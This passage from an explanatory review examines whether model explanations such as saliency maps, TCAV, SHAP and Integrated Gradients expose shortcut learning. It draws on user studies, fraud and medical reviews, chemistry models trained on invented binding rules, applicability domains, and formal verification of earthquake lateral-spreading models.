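| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only predictions and had no warning rated the two models equally. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a point less, so the explanations made them more cautious. But that rating was still a 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital or company that received it might well deploy the model. Influence functions lowered the rating of the normal model just as much.

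The warning helped only the people using TCAV, whose median rating for the spurious model fell to 2. The median stayed at 3 for people using SmoothGrad, although SmoothGrad's maps could highlight a visible signal. But the warning also made people using TCAV or no explanation more doubtful of the normal model.

An earlier experiment had somewhat better results. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used the whole background as the planted signal. Every bird in the training images appeared against the sky, and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal they had been paired with. All the attribution methods placed weight on the background, and the researchers, who had planted the signal, could easily see this.

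The 54 participants in that experiment were less sure. With Gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for a spurious one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said the spurious model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They were much more certain about a model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

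### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the three measures use different similarity functions for different kinds of explanation, so they can't be used to judge whether a heatmap is better than a list of influential images. The measures can also fail to expose a useless method. In one artificial example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for a known signal, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.

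Their alternative replaces the human reviewer with a classifier, a second machine-learning model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, labelled "spurious" or "clean", and tested whether it could correctly label explanations from the remaining 60 models. The EDS is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where random guessing would score 0.5.

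This has a basis in information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average error in bits is

loss ≈ 1 − D_JS( explanations from spurious models, explanations from clean models )

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers seldom come close enough to the ideal for this to hold, so the team reported accuracy instead.

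They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes:

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients heatmaps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.72–0.83 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.74 |
| 3dshapes | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.57–0.72 |

Every result was better than chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier could sort heatmaps almost perfectly, even for images that didn't contain the signal and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person.

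The two papers' titles contradict each other more than their evidence does. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a reviewer would notice a fault, while Cardozo's team asked whether the explanations contain any trace of it. The explanations evidently do contain a trace, which fits the weak similarity in the cause-for-concern results.

It is less clear that the classifier detected an *unknown* signal. It learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted by whether they used that signal, and the scores don't show whether it would recognise a different one. The engineer with the arthritis model has no such collection, and to build one she would have to guess that the tag was the problem and train many models with and without it. Once she had made that guess, she could test it by adding the tag to some X-rays and seeing whether the diagnosis changed.

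### Would specialists do better?

The participants in the blinded study were not experts reviewing a model in their own field. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this limitation with a field study of three professional fraud analysts who review suspicious purchases for an online merchant. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They judged 500 real transactions in each of seven conditions, with fraud at its usual rate of about 15%.

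The real explanations listed the six input variables that had most affected the model's risk score, as computed by TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees), TreeInterpreter or LIME. In two further conditions, the list contained randomly chosen variables or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

Plain accuracy would treat a $5 mistake like a $5,000 one, so the team calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost:

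loss = Σ ( 0.8 × value of each legitimate purchase declined + 3 × value of each fraud approved ) / Σ ( 4 × value of each legitimate purchase )

The weights come from the merchant's situation. A declined customer may pay another way or never return, an approved fraudulent purchase leads to refunds and penalties, and a satisfied customer brings later sales worth three times the current purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision |
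|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| With random variables | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| With irrelevant variables | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

None of the real explanations significantly changed the revenue lost compared with the risk score alone, and two made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts still felt better informed, and said they were sure of their decision over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. An earlier study with the same three analysts had credited explanations with improving accuracy, but half of its transactions were fraudulent and it counted every mistake equally.

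The new study had weaknesses too. It used only three analysts, and they saw the random and irrelevant lists last, when they might have already learned to ignore explanations. They were judging purchases rather than looking for faults in the model, so the study can't show whether they would have spotted a planted signal. It does show that professional experience doesn't guarantee a benefit from attributions, and that confidence is a poor measure of whether an explanation has helped.

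Research on doctors supports the same conclusion. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that clinicians often rate heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy, but that the more rigorous studies often find no gain in diagnostic accuracy over the AI's prediction alone. Some of these studies suggest that heatmaps make doctors more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

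### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A larger experiment also found these false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In the training images for one group of models, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For a second group it appeared on half of each, and for a third it never appeared. The first group clearly learned to use it, because their AUC fell from 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

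The attribution maps barely reflected this. Five methods gave pixels under a watermark about twice the average score, whichever group the model came from, and the highest values were for models that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in these values, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or equally common on both animals accounted for 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, produced similar pictures.

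Some of these highlights may still be faithful. The models that had never seen a watermark did worse on watermarked images, so the watermark evidently affected their output. But a reviewer can't tell from the map whether a model has learned a shortcut or is reacting to something unfamiliar. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether each pixel pushed the answer towards "cat" or "dog", and maps that showed the direction might have separated the groups better.

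*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) is more optimistic. The researchers planted coughs in recordings of emotional speech, and their explanation method located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. They think these explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. In their example, a model trained on the original recordings mainly relied on the word "great", though the cough received some weight in that model too. A developer would have to examine a recording that contained a cough and decide that the weight was too high.

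Concept methods can also raise false alarms, which qualifies TCAV's good record in the 2022 tests. Many of them check whether a concept is detectable in a model's internal activity, but a concept can be detectable without the model using it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) planted the image of a microscope lens in photographs of skin lesions. They examined a model trained without the lens, using test images in which the lens often accompanied melanoma. A linear probe, which is a standard method, gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance. Their own method, ICON, gave it less than 1% in the model's last two layers. ICON considers all the listed concepts together with the diagnosis, and credits any overlap to whichever contributes most. For models that had learned to use the lens, ICON gave it as much as 43%.

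ICON still needs someone to supply the list of concepts, but it reports how much of the model's activity the list fails to explain. For the output of a model that estimates age from brain scans, this was about 22%. The unexplained part might come from an unlisted signal, or only from a listed concept that the model represents in a more complicated way. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the figure can't show what is missing.

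In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), researchers trained classifiers on X-rays in which the direction of view correlated with the diagnosis to varying degrees. Generating versions of the images with a different view exposed this shortcut much more clearly than ordinary test scores did, but here too the researchers had to know which feature to change.

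Other teams are trying to find signals that nobody has named. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that breaks a model's internal activity into unlabelled concepts and calculates how each would change if training corrected the model's mistakes. The method flags a concept as suspect if it would strengthen when training corrects missed cases and weaken when training corrects false positives. A person must still work out what each flagged concept represents and whether it is a legitimate reason for a prediction.

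*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) gave more of that work to an AI agent, SAIA. The agent guesses what an image model relies on, creates or edits pictures to test the guess, and writes a conclusion. A separate step then generates new pictures with and without the suspected attribute. If the model's scores don't differ as the conclusion predicts, the agent starts again, for up to ten rounds.

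The team tested the SAIA agent on 130 models with built-in dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds less strongly away from a beach, without telling it what the dependencies were. When the dependency was strong, a language model acting as judge preferred SAIA's description to those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no advantage. SAIA also found dependencies that nobody had planted. For example, it found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied partly on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians.

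These results are the best evidence here that a reviewer might find an unknown signal without relying on luck. But the team created each dependency by lowering a detector's score when a second model didn't find the attribute, and such a dependency may be easier to discover than a shortcut learned in training. SAIA can also test only attributes that it proposes and can depict, and it did worse on dependencies that ran against common associations. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, so a current model might do better.

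Models with several shortcuts were a particular problem. SAIA identified both attributes in four of five models that required the two together, but in only one of five that responded to either one. Li and colleagues think it probably stopped searching after finding the first. Reviewers of the COVID-19 models, which used both the markers and the position of the shoulders, could likewise have found one shortcut and missed the other.

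## Drug-activity models that pass their tests and learn the wrong chemistry

In chemistry, researchers can invent the rule that determines every label in a dataset, rather than planting only one misleading signal. They can then train a model on the data and check whether explanations of the model recover the rule.

Drug-activity models predict whether a small molecule will bind to a particular protein, which is how most drugs work. Chemists use the predictions to choose which molecules to make and test. The input domain is every molecule that could be a drug, and nobody can test or simulate more than a tiny part of it. The tested part is also uneven, because chemists pick molecules using what they already know. A held-out test set drawn from the same data has the same gaps.

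*Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (2019) illustrates how large the gaps are. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues took a set of test molecules, made nearly every chemically valid change that adds or removes one atom or bond, and then did the same to the resulting molecules. This produced about 5,000 times as many molecules as they started with, each within two such changes of a test molecule.

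### Models trained on invented binding rules

The team wrote 16 rules using ten chemical groups, small arrangements of atoms that recur in many molecules. Under one rule, a molecule "binds" if it contains naphthalene (two fused rings of carbon) and no primary amine (a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens). They applied the rules to molecules from ZINC, a database of purchasable compounds. For each rule, they collected 1,200 molecules per combination of groups present and absent, so a rule with three groups had 8 × 1,200 = 9,600 molecules. They set aside about a tenth for testing and trained two types of neural network, a graph convolution network and a message-passing network.

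To explain the predictions, they used Integrated Gradients with a blank molecule as the reference instead of a black image. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real molecule and the blank one, so the blank molecule needs a neutral output. They brought that output to 0.5 by mixing blank molecules into the training data and labelling half of them as binding.

They then calculated an attribution AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen atom from the rule's groups scores higher than a randomly chosen atom elsewhere in the molecule. In one example, the rule required a phenyl group, a ring of six carbon atoms. The ring's atoms scored 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, and no other atom scored above 0.03, so the attribution AUC was 1. If there had been four other atoms and one had scored 0.08, it would have outscored one ring atom, leaving 23 of the 24 pairs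 in the right order and an AUC of 0.96.

For groups that a rule forbids, the team reversed the signs of the scores. If several sets of atoms could satisfy a rule, they used the set that gave the highest result, so the measure favors the model.

In this selection of McCloskey and colleagues' results, the first figure in each pair is for the graph convolution network and the second for the message-passing network:

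| Rule for binding | AUC, held-out molecules | AUC, molecules up to two changes away | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.995 / 0.999 | 0.77 / 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 / 0.990 | 0.992 / 0.915 | 0.70 / 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane, primary amine and carbonyl, but no ether | 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.975 / 0.812 | 0.76 / 0.62 |
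| Fluoride and unbranched alkane, with either a primary amine or no alcohol | 0.999 / 0.940 | 0.947 / 0.869 | 0.67 / 0.66 |

Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on the ordinary test, but their attributions got worse as the rules became more complicated. The altered molecules also showed differences between the two networks that mostly didn't appear on the ordinary test.

A low attribution AUC doesn't show how often a model will fail. For the fluoride and carbonyl rule, the message-passing network had an attribution AUC of only 0.61 but ranked the altered molecules almost perfectly.

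### Deciding whether the model or the attribution is wrong

When an attribution missed the rule, McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules to find out whether the model or the attribution was at fault.

One molecule contained all three groups that the binding rule required: a primary amine, an ether (an oxygen atom between two carbons) and a phenyl group. The model correctly gave it a 0.97 probability of binding, but the attribution gave high scores to several atoms in a ring structure unrelated to the rule. If the model had learned the rule and the attribution was wrong, changing those atoms should have made little difference. The team changed them and inserted a carbon atom between them and the amine. All three required groups remained, but the predicted probability fell to 0.20. This showed that the model had not learned the rule and that the attribution had pointed to a real weakness.

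In another case, the rule required a fluoride, an unbranched alkane (a simple chain of carbons), and either a primary amine or no alcohol. The attribution highlighted the carbon in a carbonyl group, where carbon and oxygen share a double bond. Changing that double bond to a single bond lowered the model's output from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied the rule.

This second result is harder to interpret. Turning a carbonyl's double bond into a single one normally creates an alcohol, which the rule allows only if the molecule also has a primary amine. The model may have learned that alcohols prevent binding without learning the primary-amine exception. That would still be a mistake, but the drop in its output wouldn't show that the model had relied on the original carbonyl.

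The team found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution AUC, by trying a few changes by hand on a few molecules. The failures could still be rare, since the graph convolution network scored 0.992 on nearly all the small alterations for the amine, ether and phenyl rule. Trying random alterations as well, as the COVID-19 team did with patches of X-rays, would show how much the attributions helped the search.

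The altered molecule also has to be chemically possible. The 2018 preprint *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* warns that deleting an atom can leave a structure that breaks the laws of chemistry, which could itself change the model's output.

McCloskey and colleagues assumed that Integrated Gradients was faithful and took the successful alterations as confirmation. More recent work shows why each case needs its own test. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks by hand instead of training them, so they knew exactly what each one computed. Each network detects one pattern of atoms, and none made a mistake on millions of real molecules. If an attribution highlights the wrong atoms for one of these networks, the attribution method must be at fault.

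Integrated Gradients did well on most patterns, but for one it ranked an irrelevant atom above a relevant one in about 15% of molecules. In another case, it scored a carbon atom in a ring higher than part of the pattern, even though that carbon had no effect on the answer.

The mistake arises because the method uses blends of the blank molecule and the real one. When a blend is close to the point where the network switches from no to yes, an irrelevant atom can raise the predicted activity slightly. The method credits the atom for that increase, even though the atom makes no difference to the prediction for the real molecule.

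Matuszek and colleagues also built two networks that gave identical answers for one pattern, though one of them did redundant calculations. Integrated Gradients picked out the pattern perfectly in the first network but spread its scores over neighbouring atoms in the second. An expert who saw only the second attribution might reject a model that was following the right rule. The team doesn't claim that such errors are common in trained networks, and their frequency there is unknown.

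Testing a model on altered molecules gives clearer evidence when the model fails than when it passes. One wrong answer on a molecule that obeys the rule proves that the model has not learned the rule. If the output stays the same, the attribution may be wrong, or a different alteration might have exposed the fault.

### Applying the test to a real protein

Nobody has a complete rule for which molecules bind to a real protein, but chemists often have a hypothesis. McCloskey and colleagues suggest relabelling the available molecules as if the hypothesis were true, training a model on those labels and checking whether the model's attributions recover the hypothesis.

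They tried this on molecules collected for ADRB2, a protein that many asthma inhalers act on. They hypothesized that binding requires a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to a positively charged nitrogen group. This gave 934 binding molecules and 14,290 non-binding ones. The model's AUC on held-out molecules was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores.

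The charged nitrogen group was the only part that the attributions consistently highlighted. This group alone was apparently enough for the model to separate the two sets. When the team altered a binding molecule so that it no longer fitted the hypothesis, the model's output fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

The test shows that this model, trained on these molecules, would not have learned the rule even if the hypothesis about ADRB2 were right and the measurements were perfect. A chemist should therefore hesitate to infer a binding mechanism from a similar model trained on the real measurements. The test doesn't show whether the hypothesis is right. According to the preprint, another type of network might make different mistakes on the same data.

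### Adding molecules that almost fit the rule

Sundar and Colwell looked in the data for the causes of these errors. In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020), they used simpler models that read a molecule's fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros in which a one means that the molecule contains a certain small arrangement of atoms. Each of their four invented rules required three groups, and each dataset had 600 active and 600 inactive molecules.

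One rule required active molecules to contain benzene, an alkyne (a triple bond between carbons) and a hydroxyl group. Yet benzene was not among the 20 features most strongly correlated with activity, probably because it is also common in inactive molecules. A model trained on such data can largely ignore benzene, because few inactive molecules have the other two groups but lack benzene.

Sundar and Colwell therefore added decoys, inactive molecules with some but not all of the required groups. Attributions then missed fewer relevant atoms but still highlighted irrelevant ones. The researchers could also still construct molecules that fooled the models.

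McCloskey and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. Their models learned the wrong rules even though the datasets already contained equal numbers of molecules with every combination of groups, including molecules that lacked only one group.

The remaining errors came largely from groups that tend to occur together. Ethers were not part of the rule, but they correlated with activity because they often accompany benzene and alkynes in ZINC. Sundar and Colwell measured how often features occur together in four million ZINC molecules and used this to correct the correlations in their dataset. The three strongest correlations that remained were between benzene and alkyne, benzene and hydroxyl, and alkyne and hydroxyl, which are the groups in the rule.

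The result is promising for an invented rule in which every required group must be present. But it comes from analysing the data directly, and the correction doesn't repair a model that has already learned to use ethers. A real protein may also respond to a molecule's shape or to several alternative groups, which would make the pattern harder to see.

### Attributions that agreed with chemists

Attributions did much better on real proteins in *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (Poelking, Chessari and colleagues, 2022). In fragment screening, chemists soak very small molecules into protein crystals and use X-rays to see which ones bind and where. The main dataset, from the drug company Astex, contained 1,660 confirmed hits and 26,900 confirmed misses across 52 proteins.

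Before anyone trained a model, experts looked at the X-ray structures and marked the atoms in each fragment that they thought drove the binding. For each binding site, the team overlaid all the fragments and compared a map of the experts' marks with a map of the model's attributions. The correlation between the two maps ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 across sites.

A second check did not depend on the experts' opinions. If the attributions were right, high-scoring atoms from different fragments should sit in the same parts of the binding site. These atoms clustered far more than they did when the scores were randomly shuffled, even though the model had no information about where the fragments sat in the protein.

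The models' predictions were mediocre, with an average AUC of about 0.75. The model whose attributions agreed best with the experts, with a correlation of 0.95, had an AUC of 0.77. Another model had an AUC of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.74.

Poelking and colleagues suggest that simple binding features can produce this pattern. For example, the experts and the model may both correctly mark an acid group, even though many other fragments with an acid group fail to bind. The experts hadn't systematically checked their marks against the fragments that failed to bind, so their explanation could be true but incomplete, and a match with the model's explanation would not reveal what was missing.

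The confirmed misses seem to have been important. When the team replaced them with untested fragments from a different collection, the AUC rose to almost 1 but the attributions became less concentrated. The fragments in the other collection were somewhat larger and more complex, so the model may have learned to recognise the collection, much as the COVID-19 models recognised the source of an X-ray.

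This study doesn't contradict the work on invented rules, because its conditions were more favourable. Fragments have few atoms, the collection was deliberately varied, and the experts could see each hit in place. The comparison was also fairly coarse, since it used combined maps of whole binding sites, so a model could do well without being right about every fragment. The agreement makes the attributions plausible, and the clustering is some evidence that they reflect real chemistry, but neither check tested whether altering a fragment changed the model's answer.

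*Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* reports that four attribution methods often chose overlapping sets of atoms, and that those atoms tended to touch the protein. These results are also encouraging, but all four methods use the network's gradients, so they could share the same errors.

### Predicting activity from who made a molecule

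Real datasets can contain patterns that nobody would include in a chemical rule. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) describes a meeting at which an experienced chemist glanced at some molecules and recognised whose work they were. Blevins and Quigley wondered whether models that predict a molecule's activity could be using chemists' habits in a similar way. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

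The data came from ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements, and covered 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and 600 molecules each. A model given only a molecule's fingerprint had one of the molecule's authors as its top prediction 27% of the time. Its top five predictions included one of them 60% of the time, compared with 0.15% for predictions based only on how often each author appeared. Molecules with the same core structure never appeared in both the training and test data, so the model was not just matching close copies.

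The researchers then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule was active against a protein. Its inputs were the protein's identity and the first model's 1,815 author probabilities, with no fingerprint. They compared it with models that received other information:

| Information about the molecule, in addition to the protein | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
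| Author probabilities | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Both author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 | 0.415 |

Average precision measures how well a model puts active molecules at the top of its list, and random guessing scored 0.249. The last three AUCs are practically equal, since each varied by about 0.065 between splits of the data. The fingerprint's lead in average precision is also small compared with the variation between splits.

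Blevins and Quigley conclude that much of the apparent success in predicting activity can come from information about which chemists work on which proteins. They write that the second model "never sees molecular structure at all". That is true of its direct inputs, but the author probabilities are calculated from the structure.

One of their own checks makes this a serious problem for their interpretation. They trained simple models to reconstruct parts of the fingerprint from the author probabilities, and the median AUC was about 0.9. The 1,815 probabilities evidently preserve much of the structure in another form. Two models given much the same information should perform similarly, whether or not either relies on authors' habits.

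The experiment shows that authors leave recognisable patterns in this dataset and that describing molecules in terms of authors is enough to match a simple model, but not that the fingerprint model works by recognising authors. Researchers could investigate this by replacing the authors with 1,815 arbitrary groups of similar molecules. If probabilities for those groups predicted activity equally well, authorship would have no special role.

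Blevins and Quigley recommend splitting data by author, so that a model is tested on molecules from chemists whose work was not in its training data. A large drop in performance would be a warning, but it would need interpreting, because different chemists also work on different kinds of molecules.

A chemist's style is hard to separate from the chemistry of binding, even in principle. The most recognisable author in the dataset runs a group that makes unusual ring-shaped molecules for one family of receptors. That ring identifies the group, and it may also be what makes the molecules bind. An attribution that highlights the ring would look reasonable to a chemist whether the model had learned who made the molecules or why they bind.

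### The applicability domain

Chemists formally limit their trust in a model to its applicability domain, the range of molecules and results for which its predictions have a stated reliability. The OECD, an organisation of 38 industrialised countries, includes a defined applicability domain in its principles for models that regulators use to assess chemicals.

Under the five principles, which member countries agreed in 2004, a model should have:

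1. a clearly defined property that it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined applicability domain
4. suitable measures of how well it fits its data and predicts new cases
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The fifth principle resembles a check against expert expectations, since it concerns whether the model is consistent with what scientists know about the property. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) also asks developers to say whether they chose the mechanism before building the model or worked it out afterwards. A mechanism worked out afterwards is weaker evidence, because people can often think of a reason for whatever the model has found. The words "if possible" allow regulators to accept a model that nobody can interpret.

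The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds four requirements for individual predictions, because a valid model can still give an unacceptable answer. The input must be correct, the substance must be inside the applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. Regulators should normally disregard a prediction that is clearly outside the domain. Developers can usually improve a model's measured performance by narrowing its domain, but the model then covers fewer substances. The second edition (2024) adds a standard form for reporting results that combine several predictions.

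The OECD doesn't prescribe how to calculate the domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes a software library with 11 methods for doing so. One checks whether each property of a new molecule lies between the lowest and highest values in the training data. This is easy to do, but the box formed by these ranges can contain large regions with no training molecules. Other methods measure the distance to the nearest training molecules or to the centre of the data.

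A common measure for comparing two molecules is Tanimoto similarity, which *GLACIER* (2026) uses to compare training and test data. For two fingerprints it is

T = c / (a + b − c)

where a and b are the numbers of features in each molecule and c is the number they share. If a new molecule has 40 features, a training molecule has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. The calculation is repeated for every training molecule, and the highest value shows how close the new molecule is to the data. With a cutoff of 0.4, this one would be inside the domain. With a cutoff of 0.6 it would be outside, unless another training molecule was closer.

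On average, a molecule's similarity to the training data is a useful guide to how reliable a model's prediction is. In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) trained a model to predict 11 kinds of toxicity. It separated toxic from non-toxic molecules better, and gave more accurate probabilities, when the test molecules more closely resembled the training data. But this average trend doesn't show whether any one prediction is reliable, and *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) finds distance from the training data only modestly useful for identifying a model's least reliable predictions.

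One reason is that a small change to a molecule can greatly change its properties. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) calls such cases "property cliffs" and scores each molecule by how much it differs in a property from its closest neighbours in the training data. The score can flag a cliff only where someone has measured nearby molecules.

A model can also be wrong where small changes to a molecule don't change its true activity. McCloskey and colleagues' altered molecules still obeyed the invented rule, so the right answer stayed the same. Suppose an original molecule has 40 features, a similarly altered version has 41, and they share 35. Their similarity would be 35 / (40 + 41 − 35) = 0.76, which most cutoffs would count as close. A similarity check that accepted the original would probably accept the altered version too, and would not detect that the model's output had collapsed.

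Explanations need a separate check even for molecules inside a model's applicability domain. In the invented-rule experiments, the attributions failed to identify the rule on held-out molecules from the same source as the training data. Integrated Gradients also runs the model on partly blank molecules, which fall outside any sensible applicability domain. Altering real molecules avoids that problem, but when the right answer isn't known from an invented rule, someone has to measure whether the altered molecule binds, just as researchers searching for antibiotics had to test their model's suggestions in the laboratory.

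## Checking geotechnical rules on every possible input to an earthquake model

Altering a few molecules can expose a fault in a chemistry model but can't show that the model has none. For some kinds of model, software can check whether the model follows a rule on every possible input. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) does this for models that predict sideways ground movement in an earthquake.

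Lateral spreading starts when shaking raises the water pressure in loose, waterlogged soil until the soil behaves like a liquid. Engineers call this liquefaction. The ground can then slide down a gentle slope or towards a free face, such as a riverbank, breaking pipes and foundations.

The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the earthquake of February 2011. Researchers compared images from before and after it, and counted a site as spreading if the ground had moved more than 0.3 m sideways. About 42% of the sites had. Kumar's models use four input variables:

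| Symbol | Input variable | Range in the data |
|---|---|---|
| d | Depth of the groundwater | 0.37–6.05 m |
| r | Distance to the nearest free face | 0–3.29 km |
| s | Slope of the ground | 0–10.92% |
| p | Peak ground acceleration, a measure of shaking (1 g is the acceleration of gravity) | 0.33–0.57 g |

### A model in which stronger shaking lowered the risk

Kumar's work grew out of a puzzling result. In *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on 6,505 Christchurch sites, with elevation as a fifth input variable. The model was right about 84% of the test sites. SHAP showed that shallow groundwater and a nearby river made the model more likely to predict lateral spreading, as an engineer would expect.

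Shaking was the most important variable, but its effect was often the opposite of what experts would expect. Strong shaking of 0.532 g lowered the predicted log odds of spreading by 2.05 at one site, while weaker shaking of 0.376 g raised them by 1.29 at another. This reflected the training data, in which 83% of the sites with shaking above 0.52 g had not spread.

SHAP made the problem visible at recorded sites. It couldn't show whether a corrected model would behave sensibly everywhere else.

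### Four rules for the model to obey

Kumar wrote four specifications. In each, f is the model's output in log odds, so the model predicts spreading when f is above zero.

| Rule | In words | As a formula, for all inputs in the chosen ranges |
|---|---|---|
| A | Predict no spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m | d > 5 ⇒ f(d, r, s, p) ≤ 0 |
| B | Never lower the risk because shaking is stronger | p₁ ≤ p₂ ⇒ f(d, r, s, p₁) ≤ f(d, r, s, p₂) |
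| C | Predict no spreading far from a free face in weak shaking | r > 2.5 and p < 0.35 ⇒ f(d, r, s, p) ≤ 0 |
| D | The same as C, but only on flat ground | s < 0.1 and r > 2.5 and p < 0.35 ⇒ f(d, r, s, p) ≤ 0 |

Rule B comes from soil mechanics and needs no threshold. For rule A, Kumar chose a cautious groundwater depth threshold of 5 m, citing earlier research in which liquefaction rarely showed at the surface once groundwater was deeper than 3 to 4 m.

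Rule C has a weaker basis. Kumar set its thresholds just beyond the conditions where anyone had confirmed spreading in Christchurch, so the rule partly summarises this one earthquake. Only four recorded sites fall in the region it covers, and none of them spread. Rule D covers a single recorded site. Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. Kumar included D to see whether a violation of C would persist where spreading is least likely.

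### Turning trees into a formula

A decision tree is already a set of if-then statements, so software can copy it exactly into a logical formula. Kumar illustrates this with a model of two trees, whose outputs h₁ and h₂ add up to f:

h₁ = 0.3 if d < 2.5 and p < 0.42
h₁ = 0.5 if d < 2.5 and p ≥ 0.42
h₁ = −0.1 if d ≥ 2.5 and p < 0.42
h₁ = 0.05 if d ≥ 2.5 and p ≥ 0.42

h₂ = 0.2 if r < 1, otherwise −0.3

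To check rule A, Kumar turns it around and looks for an input that breaks it, meaning one with d > 5 and h₁ + h₂ > 0. Any such input has d ≥ 2.5, which rules out the first two lines. Four cases remain:

| Shaking | Distance to free face | f = h₁ + h₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 g | Under 1 km | −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 | Spreading |
| 0.42 g or more | Under 1 km | 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 | Spreading |
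| Below 0.42 g | 1 km or more | −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 | No spreading |
| 0.42 g or more | 1 km or more | 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25 | No spreading |

The first two cases break the rule. One counterexample is a site with groundwater at 5.5 m, half a kilometre from a river, with shaking of 0.45 g. If h₂ were −0.1 near the river instead of 0.2, the highest possible total would be −0.05, which would prove that no counterexample exists and the model obeys rule A.

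Kumar's main model has 100 trees with 2,380 end points in total, which can combine in far too many ways to list. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It handles the combinations by discarding whole groups of contradictory ones, and either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. Kumar used the solver Z3 and ran every counterexample through the real model to check that the formula matched it.

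Rule B takes more work to check because it compares two inputs. A direct check on one model took 480 seconds. Kumar found that the trees can be checked separately, because if no single tree's output ever falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. Checking all 100 trees this way took 0.6 seconds. In the example above, h₁ rises with shaking at either depth and h₂ does not depend on it, so the model satisfies rule B. This shortcut can't prove that a model violates the rule, because a fall in one tree's output may be outweighed by a rise in another's.

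Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had earlier applied a similar method to collision detection and handwritten digit recognition in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019). Kumar's contribution was to check rules taken from engineering knowledge.

### What the solver found

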